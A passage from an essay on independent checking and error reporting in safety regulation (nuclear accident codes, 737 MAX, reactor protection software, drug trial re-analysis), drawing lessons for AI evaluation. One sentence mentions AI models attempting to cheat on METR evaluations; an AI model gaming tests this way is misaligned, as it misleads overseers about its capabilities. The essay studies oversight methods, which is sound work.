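After the second correction, the predicted temperature has risen by 3°F, and the sum of 41°F is still below the threshold. The operator can include both errors in the next regular report, which is due at least once a year. The third correction raises the sum to 55°F, so the operator now has 30 days to report and must include a proposed schedule for redoing the analysis or for other action to show that the plant complies. The new predicted temperature is 2,067°F, well below the limit.

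A net change of 17°F would make the code look almost correct, even though it contained three errors that happened to offset one another. They might not do so at another plant or in another accident. The rule also addresses the practice, common in the 1970s, of correcting an error and removing a pessimistic assumption at the same time. If the correction raises the calculated temperature by 60°F and the removal lowers it by 60°F, the net change is zero but the sum of the magnitudes is 120°F.

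An error of any size is also reportable if the corrected calculation breaks a safety limit. In 1978 the predicted temperature for Turkey Point 4 was 2,195°F, so correcting a 10°F underestimate would have raised it over the limit, to 2,205°F. Today the operator would have to report that error, even though 10°F is far below the threshold, and propose immediate steps to show compliance or to change the plant's design or operation.

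The 50°F threshold therefore mainly measures how reliable the calculation is, not how close the reactor is to damage. When the NRC revised section 50.46 in September 1988, it acknowledged in the Federal Register that research had confirmed the prescribed methods were highly conservative. In a real accident, the cladding would be much cooler than the codes predicted. By a rough conversion, the LOCTA error was equivalent to 150 to 190°F, at least three times the threshold.

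One limit of the rule is that the operator, usually relying on the vendor, estimates the size of its own error. An NRC reviewer can question the estimate, but somebody has to rerun the corrected code or do a separate calculation to replace it.

### The Siemens and AREVA reports

In 1997 NRC inspectors visited Siemens Power Corporation, which supplied fuel and safety analyses. They questioned how the company had checked the software in its emergency cooling models, including codes it had bought from others or modified heavily. The NRC's *Part 21 Report* (1997) describes the concern as inadequate quality assurance in acquiring and using these codes. The concern covered the company's models for both main types of American reactor, pressurised-water and boiling-water. Sheron and Rosztoczy had identified purchased codes as a weak point in 1980, because companies' procedures required no more checking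 of these than of codes they had written themselves.

Siemens gave 13 May 1997 as the discovery date and filed an interim report. The NRC appears, from the filing number, to have logged the report in mid-July, about when the 60 days ran out. Siemens had opened an internal nonconformance report and was still defining the work to be done. Where the form asked for a completion date, Siemens referred back to its description of that work, so the NRC learned of the problem in time but did not know when Siemens would resolve it.

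A companion report, the NRC's *Inadequate Documentation Associated with 17 x 17 HTC Data Reduction Code* (1997), concerned a program that turned experimental measurements into a formula for heat transfer. Inspectors had found the program's documentation inadequate and suspected that the program was wrong. By the time Siemens filed the report, it had finished evaluating the program and found no errors in it or the formula. Siemens was still preparing the missing documents and expected to complete the whole evaluation by 15 September, about four months after discovery.

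The two reports record no change at any power station, and the suspected error turned out not to exist. But Siemens had to put its conclusion in writing, with dates, where the NRC could challenge it. The finding of "no errors" was still Siemens's own, and neither report mentions an outside recalculation.

AREVA's report of 25 November 2014 was more serious. *ECCS Computer Codes wrong for Davis Besse and TMI and Oconee* (2014), from the anti-nuclear group Three Mile Island Alert (TMIA), reproduces the NRC's notice. AREVA supplied the pipe-break analysis for reactors designed by Babcock & Wilcox. Two of its fuel codes, TACO3 and GDTACO, did not adequately represent how the fuel's ability to conduct heat changes with use. Pellets that conduct heat poorly run hotter inside, so more heat is available to warm the cladding when a pipe breaks. With the model corrected, the calculated peak cladding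 temperature exceeded 2,200°F.

The notice lists Oconee 1, 2 and 3, Arkansas Nuclear One 1, Three Mile Island 1 and Davis-Besse 1 as the six affected units. It gives an event date of 19 October, 37 days before AREVA notified the NRC. If AREVA discovered the fault on that date, it used 37 of the 60 days allowed. AREVA itself reported the fault, but the notice does not identify the person or test that exposed it, or mention any reduction in power or new operating limit. Under section 50.46, the plants' operators then had to propose immediate steps.

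This was apparently a model discrepancy, not a coding error, so reprogramming AREVA's equations would not have exposed it. The reporting rules cover both kinds of fault, including those that re-derivation cannot detect but someone finds another way, such as through new measurements of used fuel.

### The alert that did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft

The 737 MAX carries two vanes that measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A cockpit alert was supposed to warn the crew when the two readings disagreed, which happens only if one of the sensors is faulty. Boeing had certified the alert as a standard feature but had tied it to an optional display, so it worked only on aircraft with that display. Business Jet Traveler, summarising an investigation by the House of Representatives, reports that about 80% of the fleet lacked a working alert.

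Claims Journal (2019) reports that Boeing knew about the fault in 2017, the year the aircraft entered service. Boeing chose to correct the alert in a software update planned for 2020, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*. Meanwhile, airlines kept flying aircraft without an alert that Boeing had certified as standard.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. In both cases a faulty angle-of-attack reading had triggered MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the nose down automatically. A working alert might have helped the pilots recognise the bad sensor, but it would not have stopped MCAS, so it might not have saved either aircraft.

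In its preliminary findings, the House Transportation Committee (2020) listed the alert among several matters that Boeing had withheld from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), its customers and pilots. According to Fierce Electronics' summary of the final report, Boeing acknowledged the fault only after the Lion Air crash. Claims Journal reports that airlines learned of it only after both accidents. Boeing may have told some people before others.

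In June 2019 the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, was still asking Boeing, the supplier United Technologies and the FAA for a timeline. A U.S. House of Representatives hearing record shows that the FAA's acting administrator wrote to him about the alert on 11 July. The Siemens reports, by contrast, each included a discovery date from the start.

The Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee prepared the final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), drawing on about two dozen formal interviews and roughly 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. Its judgements are political as well as technical, but its account of the alert does not depend on them. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the aircraft's certification had complied with the rules. The staff replied that the rules needed fixing if a compliant aircraft could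 crash twice in five months.

Delegation probably made it easier to keep the fault quiet. The FAA authorises some Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf, an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization. These employees are supposed to represent the regulator, but Boeing pays and promotes them. The committee found inherent conflicts of interest in this arrangement. When company staff do the regulator's review, they can know about a fault without anyone at the agency hearing of it. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), the committee also found that when the FAA's own technical experts objected, managers had in some cases overruled them at Boeing's request.

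The investigation also found a gap in the law. A Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, whereas federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four. According to the report, as quoted in Business Jet Traveler, Boeing had no obligation to share this result with the FAA or its customers. The committee's staff still called the omission inexcusable and argued for a disclosure requirement.

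In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires makers of airliners to give the FAA safety-critical information about their designs, even where the FAA has delegated the review. This information covers systems that can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, as MCAS can, and failures that the maker expects to be hazardous or catastrophic. If the maker later discovers something that would materially alter what it submitted, it must disclose that too. The penalty for a knowing violation is up to $1 million.

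The Act would clearly have covered MCAS, but it might not have covered the alert, because the alert controls nothing and Boeing could have argued that losing it was not hazardous. The evidence on how the Act has worked is indirect. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing's senior managers and its other employees saw the company's safety culture differently, and that Boeing employees doing FAA work could still face retaliation. The panel was examining safety culture and delegation, so we can't conclude from its findings whether companies now disclose software faults sooner. But the findings give some reason to doubt that an employee who knew of a fault would always feel free to report it.

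### Thresholds, deadlines, recipients and penalties

Boeing's engineers found the 737 MAX alert fault themselves, so independent re-derivation would have told the company nothing new. The company then judged that the repair could wait three years. A rule requiring disclosure of "important" faults would still have let Boeing decide whether this one was important.

A numerical threshold removes much of the judgement from reporting. An operator with a 55°F total has to report within 30 days even if everyone involved thinks the reactor is safe. Smaller errors still reach the NRC in the annual report, so the regulator can notice a code that keeps producing them. Not every fault has a natural numerical measure. For the 737 MAX, a workable equivalent would have been a requirement to report any certified feature that did not function on delivered aircraft. In AI, a regulator could use a percentage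 change in a reported score. This might catch corrections such as METR's, which changed a model's time horizon by up to 20%.

Deadlines matter most while a company is still evaluating a concern. The strict 48-hour rule of the 1970s had little effect because General Electric could study a concern for nine months first. Interim reports are more useful because they let a company take longer over a difficult problem, as Siemens did, but require it to disclose the problem in the meantime.

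The report also needs to go to someone outside the company who can act on it. Part 21 requires a director or responsible officer to call the NRC's Operations Center. Under section 50.46, the holder of an approved reactor design must also inform any operator or applicant relying on it. The same arrangement would have helped airlines flying the 737 MAX, because they could have told their pilots not to rely on the alert while they waited for the update.

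Part 21 penalizes failing to report an error, not the error itself. AREVA's fault affected six reactors, and the rules gave the company every reason to notify the NRC promptly. If the fine had been for having a defective model, AREVA's lawyers might have wanted to spend longer evaluating the fault before reporting it.

### Whether strict duties stop companies from looking

A company that must report every error it finds might prefer not to find any. This worry has some basis in Part 21, which penalizes individuals who knowingly fail to report an error but not a director who never learns of one.

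We can set out the incentive with a simple model. Let $p$ be the chance that a code contains a serious error, and $k$ the cost of a thorough search that would find it. If the company finds the error and reports it, the correction costs $a$. If someone else finds it later, the disruption costs $b$, and the chance of this is $q$. A search saves money when

$$p(qb - a) > k$$

The objection is right that a strict duty to report raises $a$, because the company can no longer correct the code quietly. But the result also depends on $q$, the chance that outsiders would find the error. Suppose $k = 2$ person-years, roughly the effort Combustion Engineering put into reviewing STRIKIN-II, with $p = 0.5$, $a = 1$ and $b = 10$ in the same units. The search is then worthwhile only if $q$ is more than one half. If $b$, the loss from late discovery, were 20 instead of 10, $q$ would only have to exceed one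 quarter.

Combustion Engineering gave two reasons for that review, the disruption caused by a late discovery and the NRC's concern about small errors. Both fit this model. In this case, a strict attitude to errors led to more searching. The explanation calls for some caution because it is one company's answer to a question from its own regulator, although the company had done the review before anyone asked.

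Sheron and Rosztoczy's comparison of code files also counts against the objection. Companies kept better files for the cooling codes, where the reporting duty was strict, than for the others. The NRC staff attributed this mainly to the stricter requirements and the NRC's greater attention to those codes. If strict duties had made companies avoid learning about their own errors, we might expect the opposite. Companies also reported many more errors in the cooling codes, but they had to report those, so we cannot tell from the figures where they looked hardest.

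Babcock & Wilcox and General Electric had the same duty but did not search as thoroughly. In Siemens's case, inspectors raised the questions. Sheron and Rosztoczy had recommended that inspectors and technical reviewers carry out such inspections together and more often, and that a code's files be inspected before the NRC approved the code. In the model, inspections, audit calculations and outside re-derivation all raise $q$ without making it more expensive for a company to admit an error.

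The NRC is now considering changes that could lower it. Its proposed rule of July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let operators change some analysis methods without prior review if they adopt an acceptable programme for validating their models. A voluntary quality assurance scheme for applicants who meet certain conditions would also allow the NRC to stop overseeing some suppliers "when appropriate". Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains that the NRC would review how an operator establishes that its models are credible, instead of reviewing each model. The agency argues that current rules can require a licence amendment simply because an operator wants to use a better tool.

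That may well lead to more accurate codes. The proposal would not amend Part 21, so suppliers would keep their general duty to report defects. But they can report only defects that somebody has found, and the Siemens reports began with the kind of supplier inspection that the NRC might do less often. The NRC hopes to send a final rule to its commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

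## Independent checks of reactor protection software in Britain and Canada

Protection software runs inside the plant, unlike the codes that the NRC checked in the 1970s, which predict what would happen in an accident. It reads the sensors many times a second and shuts the reactor down, or "trips" it, when a measurement reaches its limit. Darlington in Canada and Sizewell B in Britain both used computers for this, and in each case the regulator made the licence depend on independent analysis of the program.

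Small mistakes in an accident code can be mistaken for legitimate differences in modelling, but protection software can have an exact specification. For any set of readings, it should either trip the reactor or leave it running, so a checker can investigate every departure from the specification, however small. Some AI evaluation software can also be specified exactly, such as a script that scores answers or a program that fits a curve. But protection software is also part of the product whose safety is in question. In that respect, it corresponds to the AI model itself, which has no such specification.

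### Darlington's shutdown systems

Darlington, east of Toronto, has four reactors, each with two independent shutdown systems. One drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. For *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993) interviewed the people who built and checked the software. They counted about 7,000 lines of FORTRAN for the rod system, 13,000 lines of Pascal for the liquid system and 6,000 lines of assembler code across the two.

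Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) developed the systems for the utility, Ontario Hydro. In 1982 the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, said it had no objection in principle to computers. In 1985 its auditors found that the developers were not always following their own plan, and the board complained that they had started coding before issuing the specification. By 1987 the board could not tell from the documents whether the software met its requirements.

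The board hired David Parnas, a computer scientist, who recommended restructuring the software so that a reviewer could follow it. Ontario Hydro refused because testing had revealed no safety problem and the company thought a rewrite might introduce new mistakes. Its own internal review then concluded, in November 1988, that the software did not meet its original design standards. In January 1989, Parnas proposed that the existing code should no longer delay the licence if a detailed analysis showed that it matched its specification and did nothing else.

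Ontario Hydro reluctantly agreed to the analysis. In *Parnas Tables*, a talk about his time on the verification team, Kelly explains that the company was paying interest on billions of dollars for a station that could not yet earn money. The analysis looked cheap by comparison, as long as it did not delay the licence.

### Comparing the code with the requirements

*Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes the procedure, which Wassyng had worked on as a contractor.

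One team used the existing documents and engineers' knowledge of the reactor to write the required behaviour as mathematical tables, which gave the correct output for every range of inputs. Another team worked from the code and produced a "program function table" for each subprogram, which also related outputs to inputs. This required eliminating all the programmer's intermediate variables. A separate team, independent of the code analysts, then compared the two sets of tables and investigated whether any mathematical difference would change what the system did.

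Here is an invented example. The requirement is that the reactor must trip when the pressure $P$ reaches the limit $L$. The program has two lines:

```
D = P - L
TRIP = (D > 0)
```

The analyst substitutes the first line into the second, which removes $D$ and leaves a trip whenever $P > L$. The comparison then looks like this:

| Pressure | Required | Code |
|---|---|---|
| $P < L$ | No trip | No trip |
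| $P = L$ | Trip | No trip |
| $P > L$ | Trip | Trip |

The code is wrong when the pressure exactly equals the limit. A tester who tried one value just below the limit and one just above it would have seen two correct results. The tables cover every value, so comparing them exposes the mistake without anyone guessing which value to test.

Someone still has to decide whether the discrepancy matters. The rod system repeated its calculation about every 50 milliseconds, so the reactor would trip almost immediately anyway if the pressure were rising, but it would never trip if the pressure settled exactly at the limit. At Darlington, Ontario Hydro's safety division resolved such discrepancies, and the developers changed the code only where there was a safety concern.

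This is close to re-derivation, but the analysts worked partly in reverse, reconstructing a specification from the vendor's code instead of writing new code from the specification. They needed the complete source code but did not have to build a second shutdown system. Their independence was limited because the teams worked for Ontario Hydro and AECL. Richard Taylor, the regulator's consultant, provided an outside check by reviewing the proofs that the tables matched. He also wrote many proofs of his own and questioned Ontario Hydro when his results differed.

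### What the analysis found and what it cost

Parnas told Craigen and colleagues that the review had found a major error, since corrected, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. The error came from an ambiguity in the documentation. Taylor also reported discrepancies and errors, some in the new tables rather than the software. The AECL engineer who led the work on the requirements remembered no major discrepancies and thought the proofs had added little beyond convincing the regulator. Slides from the University of Limerick (2005) report 218 discrepancies, found after six years of careful testing at what was probably Darlington, and only one more error exposed by 15 years of later use.

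Ontario Hydro also hired the computer scientist Nancy Leveson to review the software. A fault tree analysis, which starts from a dangerous outcome and works backwards to see whether the program could cause it, found no error that could lead to a hazard. It still prompted 42 changes. According to Kelly, the regulator did not accept the work based on Leveson's method as sufficient verification.

The table comparison took an estimated 35 person-years. At one point 25 to 30 people were working on it, almost entirely by hand, with the tables in Microsoft Excel. Wassyng, who had expected to stay for six weeks, stayed for nearly ten months. Kelly gives an example of a fairly complex routine with 34 executable lines and estimates that it would need about 21 pages of tables.

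Estimates of the cost differ. Craigen and colleagues put the whole computer system, including hardware, at about C$16 million, a quarter of which, C$4 million, went to verification. Kelly gives two figures in the same talk, more than $18 million and more than $30 million. The $18 million is a rough calculation, apparently based on 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour. Even C$4 million is four times what Ontario Hydro had hoped to save by using computers.

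The delay probably cost more than the analysis. Problems with the shutdown system held up the licence by at least two or three months, and perhaps by as much as a year. Interest was C$20 million a month, so even the low estimate comes to C$40 million to C$60 million. The station had other problems at the time, including vibration and faulty bearings, so we can't attribute every lost month to the software.

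Kelly concluded that this money had bought "no increase in safety". He argued that the analysis had concentrated on whether the code met its requirements and had ignored the compiler, the timing, the computer's arithmetic and the small operating program underneath. Craigen and colleagues report that the regulator did not believe the software's quality had improved either, although it was finally convinced that the code was adequately correct and safe.

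Kelly's verdict is hard to reconcile with the major error Parnas described, but he is right that a company can spend a great deal to learn that its software was already mostly sound. The regulator needed that knowledge to issue a licence, and Parnas was certain that the shutdown system would otherwise have remained an obstacle.

### A licence with a redesign attached

The board allowed Darlington to start at 1% power in November 1989, after the analysis of the rod system, and to run at full power the following February. In its letter, the board called the software acceptable for the present but "unsuitable in the longer term" and required a redesign.

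According to Wassyng and colleagues, the initial licence allowed no changes to the shutdown systems, because the regulator thought it would be difficult to judge a change without repeating the entire verification. An AI developer that regularly revised its harness or grader would have the same maintenance problem if each revision required a new re-derivation.

Ontario Hydro and AECL planned the redesign's verification in advance. They wrote mathematical requirements and a mathematical design, then checked the design against the requirements and the code against the design. This replaced one enormous comparison with two smaller ones. They listed the changes they thought likely and confined each to a single module. They also specified constants as ranges, so that an engineer could adjust a value within its range without a new proof. Lawford and Wassyng say the redesign used formal verification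 partly to make the software easier to modify and partly to avoid unnecessary trips, which are expensive because coal or gas stations have to replace the lost power.

The regulator chose a "slice" of the finished product, from requirements through to code, and had the developers walk through it, rather than repeating all this work itself. The developers could not predict which slice it would choose, so they had to prepare everything properly. Wassyng and colleagues recommend this as a general model for certification, provided the regulator already trusts the people and the process.

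The method takes much less work than a full check, and it should expose a developer whose work is poor throughout, but it can easily miss isolated mistakes. A slice that covers a tenth of the program has only about a one in ten chance of including any particular faulty line.

### Sizewell B and the installed program

At Sizewell B, a pressurised-water reactor in Suffolk, the independent work included a check on the compiler, one of the things Kelly thought the Darlington analysis had neglected. The plant's computers run machine instructions that a compiler produces from the programmers' source code. A faulty compiler could turn correct source code into an incorrect program, or somebody could install the wrong version.

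Analysts therefore used static analysis, which works out a program's behaviour without running it, to examine the source code, and also compared that code with the program installed in the protection system. In dynamic testing, testers then ran the system on simulated plant conditions and compared its responses with the correct ones. This could expose timing or hardware faults that the other two checks did not cover, but only for the conditions the testers chose.

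Similarly, a reviewer of an AI evaluation may approve the grader's code without knowing whether the developer used that version to produce the reported score. Re-deriving the score from the model's stored attempts would test this directly.

### Britain's two-part test

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, sets out its current expectations in a guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023). A company that operates or plans to operate a nuclear site must provide two kinds of evidence, called production excellence and independent confidence-building measures.

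Production excellence concerns how the supplier made the system. The supplier should follow recognised standards, manage quality properly and have people who did not design the system test every function. If an assessment reveals a weakness, the company must compensate with further activities aimed at it.

Independent confidence-building measures apply to the finished software, after the supplier has completed its own tests and any compensating work. A team independent of the supplier should check the whole final product, preferably by different methods, as well as the design process and the test programme. The company cannot count the same analysis both as compensation for poor production and as independent confirmation unless the two uses are suitably different, for example in the tools they employ.

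Statistical testing can contribute a number. Suppose that a system fails on a fraction $p$ of the occasions when the plant needs it. The chance that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 99% confidence that $p$ is no more than one in 10,000, the tester needs

$$(1-10^{-4})^n \le 0.01$$

which gives $n \approx 46{,}050$, with no failures. ONR's guide rounds this to 46,000. A claim of one failure in 1,000 needs only about 4,600 tests. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble the situations that the system will meet in service, and no number of additional tests can correct for a poor choice.

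ONR regards one failure in 10,000 demands as the lowest failure rate that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. If the company cannot justify its claim robustly enough, it should claim no better than about three failures in ten demands. The most important safety functions may require more than one protection system. If one of these uses a computer, ONR expects another to work without one.

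If the independent team finds many faults, the policy requires the company to correct them, re-examine its production process for similar mistakes, and then repeat enough of the independent measures on the corrected system. This is stricter than the American practice of the 1970s, when some vendors corrected an error without searching thoroughly for others.

The US regulator performs audit calculations itself, but in Britain the company must arrange the independent checks and obtain the access they require, including the source code for static analysis. ONR then judges the evidence. This keeps vendors from relying on the regulator to verify their work, which worried Sheron and Rosztoczy. But the company also chooses the checkers, so for the most important systems ONR asks for people independent of the checking team to justify that the team's combination of methods was adequate and rigorous.

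### When the component is a learned model

ONR has commissioned work on whether this test can apply to AI. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), which the consultancy Adelard wrote to advise ONR, supports the underlying principles but raises practical questions about independent checks.

The guide calls for "complete" checking of the finished software, but it is unclear what this would mean for a learned model. At Darlington, analysts could derive a table from each subprogram and compare it with the requirements. Part of a learned model's specification may exist only as examples of correct answers in the training data, which would leave the checker with no separate statement of those requirements. The consultants could not say which tools would provide the "searching analysis" that ONR wants.

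Testing is also difficult, because inputs such as camera images vary in many ways. A defect can lie between two test cases that the model handles correctly. In the report's example, an image classifier might identify a traffic light correctly 80% of the time, whereas a protection system at ONR's limit is allowed to fail only once in 10,000 demands. Statistical testing is still possible, but the tester has to show that the test images represent the images the model will receive in service.

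The consultants also found that ONR had not clearly explained why it required both kinds of evidence. Each might be meant to show on its own that the system is fit for use. The independent measures might instead target weak points in the production evidence. Or production excellence might concern only the quality of the process and its outputs, while the independent measures establish fitness for use. The choice between these readings matters for AI because standards for producing learned models are relatively new, and a company might hope to make up for weak production evidence with more independent tests. ONR's 2023 guide allows some trade-off but requires both parts to be sound.

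Adelard's later report for ONR, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), still lists missing specifications, opaque decisions and the limits of testing among the main obstacles. It mostly considers models that stop learning before deployment. If a model kept learning in service, the company would have to show that every possible change was safe, which Adelard thinks is infeasible in most cases. The report recommends assessing the whole system around the model, including its human operators and any automatic monitors, before analysing the model. Like the 2021 report, it is advice to ONR, not ONR policy.

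*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) shows how this could work, using a hypothetical robot that surveys a pond of spent nuclear fuel. The robot navigates with the help of a learned image classifier and might hit the wall or the fuel. In the simpler design, flexible whiskers surround the robot, and if one touches something, it operates a switch that cuts power to the propellers. The company can calculate the switch's reliability and have someone independent check it. The safety case makes no claim about the classifier; Anderson and Dennis did not think such a claim was feasible at the time.

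Anderson and Dennis also describe a more capable design, in which a separate sensor detects obstacles and a program with explicit rules steers the robot away. Analysts could verify the rules mathematically, but Anderson and Dennis judged that the tools for this were not yet mature enough. Here too, the safety claim depends on the conventional sensor and the rules, not on the learned classifier.

Both designs depend on knowing which physical action prevents the accident. A robot that stops or turns away in time will not hit the wall. A developer claiming that its model cannot help with a cyberattack has no equally simple action to rely on, so it has to base its safety case on a claim about the model itself.

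## Re-analysing the data behind medicines

As with a learned model, nobody can work out all of a medicine's effects from a specification, so the manufacturer has to give it to patients, record what happens and calculate whether it helped or harmed them. American and European regulators both require this evidence, but they have checked the calculations differently. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives data on each patient and recomputes the main results. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has mostly assessed the company's own analyses, though since 2022 it has been running a pilot that uses data on each patient.

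### What an FDA statistician does

In a clinical trial, doctors enter each patient's measurements and illnesses on case report forms, and the company turns these into electronic datasets in a standard format. Some datasets stay close to the original records, while others contain values the company has derived, such as whether each patient counts as having responded to treatment. The FDA also asks for the programs behind the main results, so its statistician can re-run the company's analysis or write a new one.

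The FDA first checks that the application is complete. Clinical Research News' *An Application Now Rests with the FDA* (2021) lists the material to go through, including the datasets, the guides to them, annotated case report forms and the reports on how the company ran its trials. If required data are missing, the FDA can refuse to file the application, which means it will not begin a full review. It has 60 days to decide whether to file it.

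The statistician then analyses the data independently. According to Pharmaceutical Market Europe (2022), this means trying to validate the most important findings on efficacy and safety, then looking for weaknesses in them. The statistician examines which data are missing, which patients dropped out, whether the results are consistent and whether the benefit still appears when a different method is used.

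Reviewers may also disagree with the company about which patients to count. An older FDA handbook page, *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, describes medical reviewers who redefine the group of patients suitable for analysis, or test the drug's effect in a subgroup that the company did not examine. A medical reviewer who gets a different result from the company's will probably ask the statistician to re-analyse the data. The statistician then writes up the work. CDER (2005), the FDA's drug division, told its statisticians to use one template for reviews of all original applications and supplements.

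An invented example shows why reviewers do more than repeat the company's arithmetic. A company gives a drug to 200 patients and a placebo to another 200. In the drug group 40 people drop out, and 100 of the remaining 160 improve. In the placebo group 20 drop out, and 90 of the remaining 180 improve.

| Who counts | Improved on drug | Improved on placebo | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
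| Only patients who finished | 62.5% | 50% | 12.5 points (2 to 23) |
| Everyone, with dropouts as failures | 50% | 45% | 5 points (−5 to 15) |

Both rows are correct calculations from the same data. The first seems to show that the drug works, while the second leaves real doubt. Someone who re-ran the company's program would confirm the first row and might never see the second. METR faced the same kind of choice when deciding whether to count cheating attempts as failures. A drug company is expected to write down its rule before it sees the results, so a reviewer can tell whether it picked the flattering row afterwards.

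When the FDA's statistician applies the company's planned method to the company's data, the result should match the company's almost exactly. Even a small difference points to a mistake, unlike in the NRC's audit calculations. But a recalculation repeats any error in the dataset, such as a heart attack that a doctor recorded as indigestion.

### Europe's pilot

European regulators can already ask a company for its patient-level data. According to EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*, in practice they receive summaries or PDF lists of individual patients, which are hard to analyse and can slow the evaluation.

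The pilot began in September 2022 with a target of about ten applications over two to three years. Companies volunteered, as did the teams from national medicines agencies that assess applications for EMA's main scientific committee. The analysts used the data to examine benefits and harms, to study how the body processes and responds to the drug, and to choose which trial sites to inspect. EMA also wanted to compare staffing the work with the national teams, its own employees or a contractor.

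EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* covers the first five applications, up to December 2023. The national teams and the contractor had both completed analyses. EMA recommended that its own staff do some of the analyses in the next phase, since a contractor working to a fixed timetable and scope could be less flexible. Participants said they had answered some questions from the data instead of sending them to the company. They found statistical analysis most useful for complicated applications and for medicines whose benefits narrowly outweighed their risks or might not outweigh them.

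The pilot also showed that the agencies had limited knowledge of the standard data formats and needed more people who could program statistical analyses or model a drug's effects. EMA found no evidence that the extra work had impaired the assessments. It proposed simple descriptive analyses for every application and deeper work only for selected ones.

In EMA's survey, 83% of respondents saw added value for assessment and decision-making in at least one of the areas listed, and 93% saw added value for choosing inspection sites. These percentages are weak evidence because EMA received 47 of a possible 74 responses, some from the same person about different applications, and most participants had chosen to take part. More importantly, EMA asked whether the data seemed useful but did not report how often the data had changed an assessor's opinion about approving a medicine.

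By June 2025 the pilot had included ten applications (Psarelli, 2025, *Submission of clinical study data at EMA*). Eight were for new authorisations, two of them for biosimilars, which are close copies of existing biological medicines. The other two were for changes to medicines already on the market. EMA extended the pilot until further notice and planned a follow-up report for the end of 2026. It has since called the pilot successful and linked it to the EU's new pharmaceutical law.

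EMA (2026) announced the publication of that law on 3 December. It enters into force on 23 December (RAPS, *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month*, 2026), but most of the rules apply only 24 months later (Arthur Cox, *EU Pharma Package*, 2026). Under the European Commission's original proposal, companies would routinely submit patient-level data with each new application. Regulators would not have to recompute everything. Psarelli expects them to analyse the data in more depth for complex applications and for companies that do not cooperate.

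### Judging the heart attacks again

Rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia, became controversial in 2007, when a combined analysis of many trials suggested that it increased the risk of heart attacks. GSK's main evidence against this was a trial called RECORD. The trial assigned about 4,400 patients to either rosiglitazone plus one older drug (metformin or a sulfonylurea) or both older drugs without rosiglitazone.

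Doctors and patients in the RECORD trial knew who was taking rosiglitazone. A committee of specialists judged possible heart attacks and strokes without that knowledge, but it could judge only the cases that reached it. A doctor who believed in the drug might have been slower to refer a patient with chest pain. Duke Health's *Re-Analysis of Diabetes Drug Finds No Higher Heart Attack Risk* (2013) notes that the trial drew criticism at a July 2010 meeting of the FDA's outside advisers. An FDA reviewer had read patients' files and reported possible heart problems that were missing from the count. Recalculating the result from GSK's final dataset would not have resolved the dispute, because that dataset might not have included the disputed cases.

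The FDA therefore required GSK to commission a new assessment of every death, heart attack and stroke. Mahaffey (2013) reports that the Duke Clinical Research Institute did the work and was to receive all the raw patient-level sources. The FDA asked it to judge the cases twice, once by RECORD's original definitions and once by newer ones the FDA was developing. This helped separate mistakes in applying a definition from disagreement about the definition.

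Lopes (2013) describes the method. The institute first had to find every death and every suspected heart attack or stroke, including any that the original investigators had not referred. It screened the trial database automatically and had staff read the case report forms. It also searched for patients who had dropped out of contact and asked hospitals for more documents. Specialists then judged each suspected case without knowing which drug the patient had taken. The search added 328 person-years of survival data, bringing the total to 25,833.

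The results below are hazard ratios, the rate of an event in the rosiglitazone group divided by the rate in the comparison group. A ratio below 1 favours rosiglitazone. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Original result | After re-adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke | 0.93 (0.74–1.15) | 0.95 (0.78–1.17) |
| Heart attack | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | 1.13 (0.80–1.59) |
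| Death from any cause | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) |

In the new count, 68 patients on rosiglitazone had heart attacks, against 60 in the comparison group. The figures for strokes were 50 and 63, and those for deaths from cardiovascular or unknown causes were 88 and 96. The institute concluded that its results were consistent with the original ones (quoted in the medical journal NEJM, 2013).

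This was strong evidence that misjudged or missing cases had not produced RECORD's result, but weaker evidence that the drug was safe for the heart. The interval for heart attacks runs from 20% fewer to 59% more, and judging the same patients again could not narrow it much. It also could not correct for the doctors having known which drug each patient was taking, which may have affected the care they gave.

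In 2010 the FDA severely restricted rosiglitazone, and European regulators took it off the market. In November 2013, after the re-adjudication and another meeting of its advisers, the FDA announced that it would lift most of the restrictions. The drug did not return to Europe. The FDA's decision came about three years after the trial drew criticism, and by then most doctors had switched their patients to other drugs.

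The equivalent in AI evaluation would be to search for attempts the developer had left out, then mark the model's stored transcripts again with a new grader.

### The Duke cancer predictors

Another group at Duke University had meanwhile published predictors, learned models that were tiny by current standards, which were supposed to choose the right chemotherapy for each cancer patient. Baggerly and Coombes, statistical researchers at a cancer centre in Texas, tried to rebuild the predictors and could not get the published results without introducing mistakes.

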